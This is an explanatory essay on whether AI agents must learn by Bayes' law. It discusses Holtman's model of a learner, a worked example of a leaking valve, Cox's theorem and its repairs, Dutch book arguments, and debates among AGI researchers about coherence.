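# Must a learning machine follow Bayes' law? Constraints on how AI agents learn, and what they add to safety

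## What is asked, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in sensor readings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. To choose well, it needs to predict the probable results of each available action. Engineers can seldom write these predictions down in advance, so they build the agent to learn them from its observations. Bayes' law is a formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay contains its core ideas. Many researchers hold that an agent can learn by Bayes' law, and some hold that it must. Others think that probabilities may properly change in other ways, that a single set of probabilities cannot express what an agent does not know, or that Bayes' law is sound but leaves nearly everything about a learning machine undecided. The dispute matters for safety because an agent with a harmless goal can still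 cause a disaster if it mispredicts the results of its own actions.

### A model of learning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) offers a model of learning general enough to express all of these views. The paper is about safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman leaves the inner workings of the learning system unspecified so that the model covers both existing systems and ones that nobody has built yet.

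The environment in this model is a function S, where S(s', s, a) is the probability that the world enters state s' if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent has no direct access to S. It has an observational record, a list that gains one entry at each time step, containing the new state, the previous state and the action taken between them. The record may start empty or with many observations from earlier training, perhaps in a simulator. The learner is the procedure that takes this record and returns a predictor L, a function of the same form as S. The agent then plans by working out which actions would serve its goal if the world behaved as L predicts.

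Holtman calls a learner perfect if, from some time onward, L equals S exactly. That is trivial in some toy worlds and generally impossible in complex real ones, so he relaxes it. A learner is reasonable if there is a time t* such that, for every later time t,

P(L_t ≈ S) = 1

where L_t is the predictor that the learner returns from the record at time t. The sign ≈ stands for "close enough", and what is close enough depends on the application. An engineer might settle it with a benchmark, a standard test that compares L with S, and accept any predictor above a minimum score. Where the agent's sensors show only part of the world, Holtman compares the sensor readings that L projects with the ones that actually arrive.

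The definition doesn't include the agent's goals, so an agent with terrible goals can still have a reasonable learner. It also doesn't restrict how the learner gets from the record to the predictor. A neural network, a table of counts and an explicit calculation with Bayes' law all qualify if their predictions are good enough.

The comparison, though, is with S and not only with the record. Holtman describes a predictor that is a giant lookup table of the state that followed each recorded state. It scores perfectly on everything the agent has seen, but it never uses the action a, so it is useless for choosing between actions. Many predictors can fit the same record equally well, so a learner needs something besides the record to pick a good one. Most designs use a form of Occam's razor, preferring the more compact of two predictors that fit equally well. If the record is large, and especially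 if the agent has sometimes tried actions at random, this preference will usually yield a predictor that responds to actions as the world does.

The question starts from Holtman's observation that many discussions treat probability theory as an obviously correct system for learning about the world, and that people express this view by insisting on Bayes' law. In his model, this demand is a "further reasonableness constraint", which restricts how the learner may interpret the record, in addition to the requirement that L ≈ S. The demand therefore needs a separate justification, because predicting well does not by definition require following Bayes' law. Holtman thinks such constraints may still be worth having, because nobody can test a learner on every case.

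Other work places different conditions on a learner. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016), a work in formal learning theory (the mathematical study of which questions a learner can settle from data), likewise treats a learner as a map from sequences of data to beliefs, and requires the beliefs to be logically consistent whenever the data are. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, require much more. On their definition, a machine learns a true probability only if its estimate converges to that probability and the machine can derive this convergence from its record, without assuming in advance that the data are, for instance, independent draws from one distribution. A system with an excellent benchmark score but no such derivation would not have learned the probability in Kim and Kang's sense, though Holtman would consider it reasonable.

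### Bayes' law and a leaking valve

For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, Bayes' law is the equation

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | e) is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all hypotheses. An agent conditions when it replaces its prior with the posterior each time it becomes certain of an observation.

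Suppose an agent runs a small plant and opens a valve to fill a tank. The valve is either faulty or sound, and the agent cannot see which. Its condition does not change. Each time the valve is opened, it has a 0.5 chance of spilling if it is faulty and a 0.1 chance if it is sound, whatever happened at earlier openings. The agent's prior for "faulty" is 0.2. The agent opens the valve, and it spills.

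| Valve | Outcome of the opening | Probability before | Probability after a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| faulty | spill | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.556 |
| faulty | no spill | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 |
| sound | spill | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.444 |
| sound | no spill | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |

Before the opening, the predicted chance of a spill is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning in two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. After a spill, the probability of "faulty" rises from 0.2 to 0.556. The ratio between the two remaining rows stays at 10 to 8. Preserving ratios is central to the method because both rows contain a spill, so the spill alone gives no reason to favour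 one over the other.

The predicted chance of a spill at the next opening also rises, to 0.556 × 0.5 + 0.444 × 0.1, or about 0.32. In Holtman's terms, the two hypotheses are two candidates for S, and the predictor L is their average, weighted by the posterior. If the first opening had not caused a spill, the probability of "faulty" would have fallen to 0.10 / 0.82, or about 0.12, and the predicted chance of a spill to about 0.15.

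### What "being Bayesian" runs together

The valve agent does three separable things, and an argument for one of them need not support the others.

An agent is coherent if the probabilities it holds at any one time obey the axioms of probability. An agent that gave "faulty" 0.2 and "sound" 0.9 would be incoherent, because the probabilities of two exclusive possibilities that cover every case must sum to 1. Coherence does not cover how an agent's probabilities change from one time to the next.

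Its probabilities also change by conditioning. Suppose a different agent starts from 0.2 and 0.8, sees the spill, and moves to 0.3 and 0.7. Its probabilities are coherent both before and after the spill, but it has broken the rule for getting from one set to the other. The equation called Bayes' law is a theorem about the probabilities an agent holds at one time. It fixes how probable "faulty" is on the supposition of a spill, but it does not by itself require the agent to adopt that number once the spill has happened. That requirement is an additional claim, and much of the philosophical dispute is about it rather than the arithmetic.

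An agent's conclusions also depend on its prior. An agent that starts with "faulty" at 0.01 and conditions correctly reaches only 0.048 after the spill, and gives another spill a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.32. An agent that starts at zero stays at zero however many spills it sees. All these agents are coherent and condition correctly. Bayesians disagree about whether anything is wrong with the unusual priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

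What counts as following the law is also less obvious than it looks. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) describes a machine that only counts how often each of two observations has occurred. It stores no probabilities, but an observer can read each pair of counts as a probability distribution over a coin's possible biases, and so consistently interpret the machine as a reasoner that infers the bias. If the interpretation starts with every bias equally likely, counts of three and one represent a probability of 4/6 that the next observation will be of the more frequent kind. Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation of this sort, using a model with no parameters to learn. The claim that a system "is Bayesian" is therefore informative only if it specifies which hypotheses the system is supposed to be weighing.

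### Might, will, should and must

Holtman notes that the AGI community has long discussed whether future machines might, unavoidably will, or definitely should apply laws of this kind. People switch between these three claims, though each needs different support.

One example design is enough to show that an advanced agent *might* follow Bayes' law. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, is Bayesian by definition, and *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines a second universal Bayesian agent, Self-AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so these examples show that such an agent is mathematically conceivable but leave open whether one is possible in practice.

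The claim that advanced agents *will* follow Bayes' law is a forecast. Evidence for it would have to come from measurements on trained systems, or from an argument that training and competition push agents toward following the law.

Saying that learning machines *should* follow Bayes' law is a recommendation, and anyone making it has to weigh the benefits of conditioning against the computation it requires. In *what is probability?*, Goertzel (2007) says that an individual's beliefs obey the laws of probability completely if the individual is completely rational, and partially if the individual is partially rational. This leaves open how much of its limited time a machine should use to follow those laws more closely.

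The boldest claim is that learning machines *must* follow Bayes' law, and it usually rests on a theorem. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a text on the mathematics of neural networks, presents all of probability theory and statistical inference as the unique consequence of logical constraints on beliefs. *Plausible reasoning* (2008), a blog post on the same line of proof, applies it to machines, saying that neural networks and artificial intelligence must either reach the same conclusions as probability theory or violate one of the axioms behind it. But a machine can violate an axiom and still run, perhaps quite well, so this "must" is conditional, and its force depends on how bad it is to break that axiom.

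### Realizability

Many results about Bayesian learners also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This is easy to confuse with the weaker requirement that the agent give its hypotheses a total probability of 1. The agent must do that to apply Bayes' law to the valve, and it amounts to being certain that one of the hypotheses is true. Realizability holds only if one of them actually is true, which depends on the valve.

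Suppose that the valve is merely worn and spills three times in ten. Neither of the agent's hypotheses fits. Each spill multiplies the odds of "faulty" against "sound" by 5, and each clean opening multiplies them by 5/9, so ten openings with three spills roughly double the odds. After a hundred openings with thirty spills, the agent gives "faulty" a probability above 0.99 and predicts a spill with probability almost exactly 0.5. It has conditioned correctly throughout, but the extra data have made it more certain without making its predictions more accurate. If the application needs predictions accurate to within 0.1, this learner is not reasonable in Holtman's sense.

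A simple tally of spills would have given a figure near 0.3. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* treats this kind of tally as a Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses include every possible bias. The failure is therefore in the list of hypotheses rather than in conditioning, and Bayes' law does not specify which hypotheses to include.

### Four positions

In the mailing-list post *Re: Hempel's Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2005) argues that mathematical proofs show a consistent reasoner must use Bayesian probability theory. He adds that a program too slow to compute the Bayesian answer should still use it as the standard for checking its approximations.

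Critics of conditioning hold that an agent can have good reason to change its probabilities in ways that conditioning does not allow, even if those probabilities are coherent at every moment. In their view, this can happen when the agent works out a consequence of a theory without making any new observation.

Defenders of unsharp probabilities hold that an agent may, and sometimes should, use a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. The valve agent could then put the probability of "faulty" somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 without being more exact.

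In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, Davis grants the proofs' premises for the sake of argument but says the proofs still give a designer almost no guidance. The axioms are so weak, in Davis's view, that both sensible and absurd models satisfy them.

Davis's position is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's, since a valid proof can still be of little help to an engineer. The critics of conditioning and the defenders of credal sets disagree with Yudkowsky more directly, because they deny that the proofs establish what he thinks they do.

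## The case that every sound learner must follow Bayes' law

Two older lines of proof support Yudkowsky's claim that a consistent reasoner must use probability theory. One derives the rules of probability from requirements on plausible reasoning. The other shows that an agent whose degrees of belief break those rules will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Both are a little weaker than their reputations suggest, though later work has fixed many of their flaws.

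### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules a system for reasoning about uncertain statements would have to obey if it extended ordinary logic and agreed with common sense. He concluded that they must be the rules of probability theory, though possibly in different notation. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later built an account of scientific inference on this result and presented it as the design of a robot that reasons sensibly. Cox never listed his assumptions in one place, and other authors have reconstructed them in different ways. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, works from five explicit requirements. Here, (A | X) means the plausibility of statement A given information X, and (A | B, X) means its plausibility once the reasoner adds B to that information.

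1. Plausibility is a single real number, with a top value for statements that the reasoner knows to be true.
2. Plausibilities respect logic. Equivalent statements have the same plausibility, and every tautology (a statement true by its form alone, such as "the valve is faulty or it is not") has the top value.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A becomes more plausible.
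4. The system is universal, meaning that it can handle three statements with practically any combination of plausibilities.
5. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on (B | X) and (A | B, X). It varies without jumps, and it rises whenever either of the two rises.

The last requirement looks the most like assuming the conclusion, and Van Horn spends some effort justifying it. The plausibility of "A and B" might depend on any of four numbers: the plausibility of each statement alone, and of each given the other. It can't depend only on how plausible A and B are separately. A fair coin is as likely to land heads as tails, so "heads and heads" would then be exactly as plausible as "heads and tails", even though a single toss can't land both ways. Van Horn eliminates five of nine candidates with arguments like this. He admits that there is no completely compelling reason to choose the one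 in the list over the other three that remain. He prefers it because it is the simplest and, as far as he knows, nobody has disputed it.

The argument also requires the result to rise with both inputs. Without this requirement, a system could give "A and B" the smaller of the two inputs, as in an example by the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade. For the leaking valve, the inputs are 0.2 and 0.5, so "faulty and spills" would get 0.2. It would still get 0.2 if the agent learned that faulty valves spill nine times in ten rather than five. Many people find that wrong, though Van Horn concedes that some do not.

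The proof itself turns on a fact about the word "and". Let F be the function in requirement 5, and take three statements A, B and C. One can reach the plausibility of all three by joining A to "B and C", or by joining "A and B" to C. Both routes end at the same statement, so they must give the same number. With x = (A | B, C, X), y = (B | C, X) and z = (C | X), this means

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

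Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. Multiplication satisfies it and averaging does not. The mathematician János Aczél proved that a continuous function that rises in both inputs can satisfy it only if it is addition on some other scale. In symbols, there is an increasing function g such that g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Exponentials turn sums into products, so if w is e raised to the power g, then

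w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X)

This is the product rule of probability. It also follows that w is 1 for statements known to be true and 0 for statements known to be false.

Negation yields to the same kind of reasoning. Let S be the function that takes the rescaled plausibility of a statement to that of its negation. One can reach "B and not A" by starting from B and then denying A, or by starting from "not both A and B" and then narrowing down to the case where B holds. If x is the rescaled plausibility of "A and B", and y that of B, the two routes agree only if

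y × S(x / y) = S(x) × S(S(y) / S(x))

Denying a statement twice must also restore its original plausibility, so S(S(x)) = x. One last change of scale gives the value 1/2 to any statement exactly as plausible as its negation. The only solution left is S(x) = 1 − x, the sum rule. In the valve example, let A be "faulty" and B be "spill", so that x is 0.10 and y is 0.18. Both sides of the equation then equal 0.08, the probability of a spill from a sound valve.

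The theorem permits changes of scale. For example, a machine might store the square of every probability. It would hold 0.04 for "faulty" and 0.25 for a spill given a faulty valve, and would multiply them to get 0.01 for both together. Taking the square root of each number gives back the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.10. Van Horn's theorem is that for every system meeting the five requirements, one rescaling turns all of its plausibilities into probabilities.

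Since "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", the product rule gives P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' law. It is less clear whether the theorem also requires an agent to condition. In Van Horn's notation, "B, X" stands for the old information with B added. If an agent's information changes in just that way, and it keeps using the same method to turn information into plausibilities, then its new plausibility for A is (A | B, X) and conditioning follows. But the theorem does not forbid an agent from changing its method as well, as it would if it saw a spill and also decided that it had been trusting the valve's maintenance log too much.

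### A finite counterexample and its repairs

The associativity argument has a gap. It shows that the equation holds when x, y and z are the actual plausibilities of some chain of statements, but Aczél's result needs it to hold for all numbers in a range. A domain with finitely many possibilities has only finitely many such chains, so most triples of numbers never come up.

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011; conference version 1996) shows that the gap is real. Halpern takes twelve possibilities in four groups of three and gives each possibility a weight. Within a group, plausibilities are shares of weight. In the first group the weights are 3, 2 and 6. The first possibility has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, and those two have 5/11 of the total. The first possibility has 3/11 of the total, so the rule for "and" must turn 3/5 and 5/11 into 3/11.

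| Possibilities | Weights, apart from a common factor | What the group fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 4 to 6 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 7 to 9 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 10 to 12 | 3 − δ, 2 + δ, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Here δ is a very small positive number. Halpern uses the shifted weights in the last row only when all three possibilities in that group are still open. Once only possibilities 10 and 11 remain, Halpern goes back to the weights 3 and 2, so the share there is still 3/5.

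If F were associative, combining 3/5 with the second row's result would give the same value as combining the first row's result with 11/19. Then F(3/5, 5/19) would equal F(3/11, 11/19), and so (3 − δ)/19 would equal 3/19, which is false. Yet the plausibility of "not A" is always 1 minus that of A, and F can be perfectly smooth and increase with both of its inputs. The example therefore meets every condition that people had thought sufficient, but no rescaling turns it into probability theory. In a follow-up note, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew one charge from the first paper, acknowledging that Cox had noticed he needed the associativity equation to hold for all numbers and had assumed it. In Halpern's view, that assumption makes the theorem less appealing, because assuming associativity everywhere already comes close to assuming the product rule.

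The counterexample exposes a flaw in a proof, but it is not an attractive way to reason. Its numbers differ from ordinary probabilities by at most δ, which Halpern can make as small as he likes. An agent that used them as betting prices would also be open to the argument from bets. It prices possibility 10 at 3/5 once only 10 and 11 remain, but its prices for the whole group imply (3 − δ)/5. A bettor could combine bets at those prices to take δ/19 per unit from the agent whenever the truth lay in the last group.

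Van Horn repairs the theorem with requirement 4. If the system must handle three statements with practically any plausibilities, then every triple of numbers either occurs or can be approximated as closely as we like by one that does, and continuity extends the result to all triples. He defends the requirement by arguing that a logic of plausible reasoning is of little use if it works in only one domain, just as mathematics would have made no progress if each new subject had needed new rules of inference. He adds that even a finite domain can have infinitely many possible plausibilities. For example, the plausibility that a given atom will decay within an hour depends on the half-life of the isotope, which could be any of a continuum of values before anyone measures it.

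Halpern is not persuaded. Many domains in AI are finite, and he points out that the requirement excludes any notion of belief with only finitely many grades. This is an ordinary case, since a program that stores each plausibility in sixteen bits has at most 65,536 grades. The two are partly addressing different questions. Halpern asks what one belief function on one domain must look like, while Van Horn asks what rules could serve for all domains. Halpern's question is the natural one for a controller that will only ever run one valve. Van Horn's seems more relevant to an AGI, which would meet domains that its designers never listed.

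Another repair removes the continuity assumption. Dupré and Tipler (2006), in *The Cox Theorem*, require that plausibility behave like a quantity with units. If the scale changes from 0 to 1 to 0 to 100, the rules must give the same answer multiplied by 100. For F, this means that multiplying the first input by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant. Since F(1, y) = y, F(x, y) = xy. Halpern's F does not have this property, so the requirement excludes his example. The proof is short because the assumption is strong, and a reader who doubts the product rule has little reason to accept that assumption.

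Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, complain that most correct versions of the theorem, including Van Horn's, don't cover even the roll of two fair dice. Their axiom is that if the rules apply to an event, they must also apply, with the same function for "and", to that event together with an independent repetition of it. Repetition helps supply the missing plausibility values because statements about three separate repetitions don't affect one another, so their plausibilities can form combinations that never arise within a single trial. Repeating an uncertain event many times also drives the plausibility that it happens every time down toward the value for falsehood, which helps to fill the scale.

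This repair suits a learning machine better than the others do. A learner that could not reason about repeated openings of a valve could not learn from its record, so its designer can hardly reject the axiom on the ground that the domain is finite. The designer can still reject the single number in requirement 1, as defenders of credal sets do, and the treatment of tautologies in requirement 2. A computer that has not finished checking a long formula cannot reliably give it the top value, because it has not yet determined whether the formula is a tautology. Logical induction addresses this difficulty with a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

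### The Dutch book, at one time and over time

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on avoiding them. As Terenin and Draper describe his setting, a person names a price for a promise to pay 1 if some statement is true, and an opponent then chooses whether to buy the promise or make the person buy it. De Finetti showed that only prices that obey the rules of probability protect the person from a guaranteed loss. For example, if an agent prices "faulty" at 0.2 and "sound" at 0.9, an opponent can make it buy both promises for 1.10. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so the agent loses 0.10 either way.

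Yudkowsky used this argument in 2005 against Goertzel, who was building an AGI system called Novamente. Yudkowsky wrote that if Novamente's betting odds broke the laws of probability, he could arrange bets that it would accept one at a time but that together would guarantee it a loss.

Philosophers had attacked the argument well before that. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, observe that an agent can decline a set of bets that is certain to lose, and needs only deductive logic to see that it should. The argument has force only if someone compels the agent to name prices for everything and to take every bet at those prices. Even then, the agent may meet no bettor clever enough to exploit it. A sensible agent that was free to choose its prices would not bet at its exact probabilities either. A bet ties up money until it is settled, so an agent that wants a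 return on that money will offer prices for "faulty" and "sound" that add up to less than 1. And if an agent did name coherent prices for safety's sake, the argument would not require its beliefs to match them.

These points count against taking the betting argument literally. The usual reply is that the bets reveal a defect that exists whether or not anyone bets. If two promises together are certain to pay 1, they are worth 1, so an agent whose separate values for them add up to 1.10 has put two prices on the same thing. This reply assumes that two bets held together are worth the sum of their separate values. That is reasonable for small amounts of money, but it is close to the additivity of probability that the argument is meant to establish.

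The argument so far concerns coherence at one time. The philosopher Paul Teller extended it to learning, and credited the idea to David Lewis. The valve agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to "faulty" and 0.18 to a spill, and Bayes' law gives "faulty" a probability of 0.556 after a spill. Suppose the agent plans to move to 0.40 instead. A bettor who knows the plan sells it three bets before the valve opens, each at the agent's own fair price. If the valve spills, the bettor then buys the first bet back at the agent's new price, 0.40.

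| Bet sold to the agent | Price paid | Return if no spill | Return if spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the valve is faulty and spills | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400, from selling it back |
| 0.556 if there is no spill | 0.456 | 0.556 | 0 |
| 0.156 if there is a spill | 0.028 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Total | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The agent pays 0.584 and gets back 0.556, so it loses 0.028 per unit staked in every outcome. The first two bets together amount to a bet on "faulty" at 0.556 that the bettor cancels and refunds if there is no spill. The third bet spreads the loss over both outcomes. In general, the loss is the gap between the planned probability and the Bayesian one (here 0.156) multiplied by the probability of the evidence (here 0.18). If the agent planned a probability above 0.556, the bettor would swap all the purchases and sales.

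Bacchus and colleagues reply that the construction covers a very special situation. The agent must know in advance every experience it might have and how it will respond to each. The bettor must know at least whether each response will fall above or below the Bayesian value. If the agent has no settled plan, the bettor cannot construct the bets. The agent can also avoid the guaranteed loss by changing its present prices instead of its plan. If it prices "faulty and spills" at 0.072 rather than 0.100 and keeps the probability of a spill at 0.18, the ratio is 0.40 and the bets no longer guarantee a loss. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that the argument adds one more constraint on the prices an agent posts at one moment, and that it does not require anyone to update by conditioning.

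Defenders can accept most of this. The agent with the plan of 0.40 now values a bet on "faulty", conditional on a spill, at 0.556, but plans to value it at 0.40 if a spill happens. The bettor profits only from this disagreement. The agent can remove it by changing either its plan or its present probabilities, but either way it then plans to condition. On this reading, the argument establishes that an agent's plans for learning should fit its present probabilities. An agent that reconsiders those probabilities after the spill, for reasons it had not foreseen, has not broken any plan.

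The demand for an announced rule is a serious limitation for people, since few of us have one, but it is less serious for machines. In Holtman's model the learner is by definition a procedure from records to predictors, so it has a plan even if nobody has written it down. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it to find out what it would do after a spill. The engineer also knows which readings the sensors can give, which partly supplies the complete list. A learner that makes random choices, or that its owners keep changing, would be harder to exploit.

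The guaranteed loss also shrinks with the probability of the evidence, so the argument puts almost no constraint on how an agent responds to rare events. If an agent assigns a reading a one-in-a-million chance, even the most absurd response to it exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss of less than one millionth per unit. Wrong predictions may do the most harm after such rare readings.

### Accuracy in place of money

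In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument for conditioning that doesn't involve betting. They score probabilities by how close they are to the truth, and ask which plan for responding to evidence an agent should expect to score best. That plan is conditioning, provided that under the scoring method an agent, whatever its probabilities are, expects them to score at least as well as any others.

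Squared error is a scoring method of this kind. The penalty is the square of the difference between the agent's probability for "faulty" and the truth, which is 1 if the valve is faulty and 0 if it is sound. The agent's prior implies that the valve will be faulty in 55.6 per cent of the cases where it spills. In those cases, a plan to move to 0.556 has an expected penalty of 0.247, compared with 0.271 for a plan to move to 0.40. The agent should therefore regard the plan to move to 0.40 as worse before the valve opens.

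This argument removes the worries about compulsion and clever opponents, but the agent still compares plans in advance, over a list of possible evidence, and uses its own prior to do so. It therefore expects the accuracy it would get if the world behaved as it now predicts. The agent whose worn valve fitted neither of its hypotheses would have endorsed conditioning by this argument and still predicted poorly. So the argument supports conditioning as the best use of a given prior, but it does not guarantee that the resulting predictor is reasonable in Holtman's sense.

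### A check or a design

The dispute was more practical among people who wanted to build general AI. The exchange of September 2005 began with Hempel's paradox, a puzzle about whether seeing a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black. Goertzel had thought that his inference system, PTL, gave a better answer than probability theory. He then worked out that the two agreed, which he said did not surprise him. His remaining complaint was about efficiency. A complex system has to decide what to attend to, which of its parts to credit for a success, which new concepts to form, and which line of inference to pursue. Goertzel held that a system can do all this consistently with probability theory, but only with many added structures that the theory does not suggest.

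Yudkowsky answered that probability theory is a "sanity check", whereas Goertzel was treating it as a library of routines. He compared it to casting out nines, an old method for catching errors in arithmetic without redoing the sum. He added that designers can also use probability theory to work out how much they lose by saving on computing power. If an approximation gives an absurd result, he said, the designer should compare it line by line with the exact derivation until the mistake turns up. In an example from his own work, a colleague, Michael Wilson, had divided by zero and sent him the resulting complex formula to simplify. Yudkowsky could tell that the formula was wrong because, under probability theory, that result could not follow from those premises.

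This advice to programmers is hard to fault, and it gives Goertzel most of what he wanted because it leaves the choice of algorithms open. But it is weaker than the claim that every sound learner must follow Bayes' law. Under this advice, designers must be able to explain any departure from the exact answer, which they can do only when they can work out that answer or at least some property it must have.

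Yudkowsky also appealed to theorems that reasoning must be Bayesian if its final probability doesn't depend on the order of the evidence. But order-independence alone is not enough. Suppose an agent multiplies its odds by the square root of the factor Bayes' law prescribes. A spill then multiplies the valve agent's odds of "faulty" against "sound" by about 2.24 instead of 5, which raises the probability of "faulty" from 0.2 to about 0.36. This agent reaches the same final probability whatever the order of spills and clean openings, yet it does not follow Bayes' law. Excluding it takes a further premise, such as the Dutch book over time.

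Goertzel and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a later mailing-list exchange, which dates from 2006 at the earliest because Yudkowsky mentions an attempt he made that year. Goertzel asked whether anyone could extend the arguments of Cox and de Finetti to systems with limited resources, by showing that, among systems with a given amount of computing power, the most intelligent is the one whose reasoning comes closest to probability theory.

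Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof, and he began with cases where other methods do better. If a programmer knows that the task is to solve Sudoku puzzles, a specialised solver beats a mind that thinks in probabilities, and if the programmer knows the exact puzzle, a program that prints the solution beats both. He suggested that reasoning by probabilities is worthwhile when the programmer knows part of the structure of the environment, is very uncertain about the rest, and believes that the rest does have structure. He called this an intuitive answer that he could not yet state precisely. He had tried to solve the problem in 2006 but put it aside because he could not specify the kind of mind that would carry out the justifying argument. He proposed starting with smaller problems, such as calculating the expected performance of a program that uses standard uninformative priors, which are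 designed to favour no hypothesis.

This is a significant concession, although Yudkowsky did not present it as one. The theorems establish what a reasoner with unlimited computing power should conclude. A designer has to choose among programs that will all fall short of that ideal, and the theorems give no reason to think that a program closer to it is better.

The shortfall will usually be large. Suppose a plant has fifty valves, each either faulty or working, and a fault in one can cause a fault in another. An agent that conditions exactly must keep track of 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion. With three hundred valves, there are more combinations than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Designers avoid this by assuming that most valves do not affect one another, or by sampling a few combinations and ignoring the rest. Either way, the agent no longer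 follows Bayes' law for the problem it actually faces.

The standard reply is that approximations are good enough, and the betting arguments support it up to a point. An agent that gives "faulty" 0.2 and "sound" 0.83 is incoherent, but a bettor can extract only 0.03 per unit from it. An agent that plans to move to 0.546 after a spill instead of 0.556 exposes itself to a certain loss of about 0.002. A machine can therefore avoid most of the penalty without being perfectly coherent. But such small losses also weaken the case for requiring coherence, because a machine may do better to use its computing time on something else, such as a longer list of hypotheses. An agent can also be almost perfectly coherent and still make bad predictions about valves.

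Goertzel made his own attempt in a 2013 paper, *Probability Theory Ensues from Assumptions of Approximate Consistency*. *Aspects of Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, places the paper at the AGI-13 conference in Beijing that summer and lists probability theory among its themes as a key tool for building advanced, rational AGI. The idea in the title fits real machines better than Cox's original premises do, since no real machine is exactly consistent. A result of that form would imply that a nearly consistent machine reasons nearly by probability theory. It would not by itself settle how much computing power a designer should devote to making the machine nearly consistent, which is part of Goertzel's earlier question.

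### The forecast that exploitation will make AI coherent

Some researchers argue that the designer's choice hardly matters, because advanced AI will become coherent in any case. This argument goes back to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky. They expect people to work hard to make AGI competent, and since losing money to anyone who offers the right trades is a form of incompetence, they expect that work to remove it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the version of the argument about expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

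This version uses a theorem that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will behave as though it maximised expected utility. The argument needs to show that an agent which breaks any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a certain loss. Philosophers have constructed such trades for three of the axioms, including transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. The exception is continuity, which requires an agent to accept some risk of a bad result for a high enough chance of a good one. The closest argument for continuity concerns an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a ten per cent risk of some disaster, and also to avoid a one per cent risk, a 0.1 per cent risk and so on without end. That may be foolish, but it does not guarantee a loss. Bales thinks that an AGI with an infinite aversion to some outcome might well behave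 this way.

He also doubts that competence requires immunity to exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X even if every member has orderly preferences. Boards keep the practice anyway, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. An AGI likewise loses nothing from a weakness that no one exploits. To exploit it, someone must know about the AGI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. Such a person could often do better by lying to the AGI, and coherent preferences would not protect it from false information.

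Bales weighs these modest benefits against several drawbacks. The effort that goes into making an AI's preferences orderly could go into something more useful, such as teaching it about financial markets. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes among states of the world finely enough, and a coarser picture of the world has its own drawbacks. An AGI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to keep a cycle in its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any successor with orderly preferences must lack one of those preferences, and might use resources to get something the first system regards as worse.

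Bales still accepts a weaker forecast. He thinks the pressure toward competence will probably make AGI more like an expected-utility maximiser than it would otherwise be, mainly in situations it often meets and those where exploitation is a real danger. He mentions one consideration on the other side, that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code, which would make some forms of exploitation easier than they are against people. We might learn little even from a correct forecast, since one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by choosing suitable probabilities and values.

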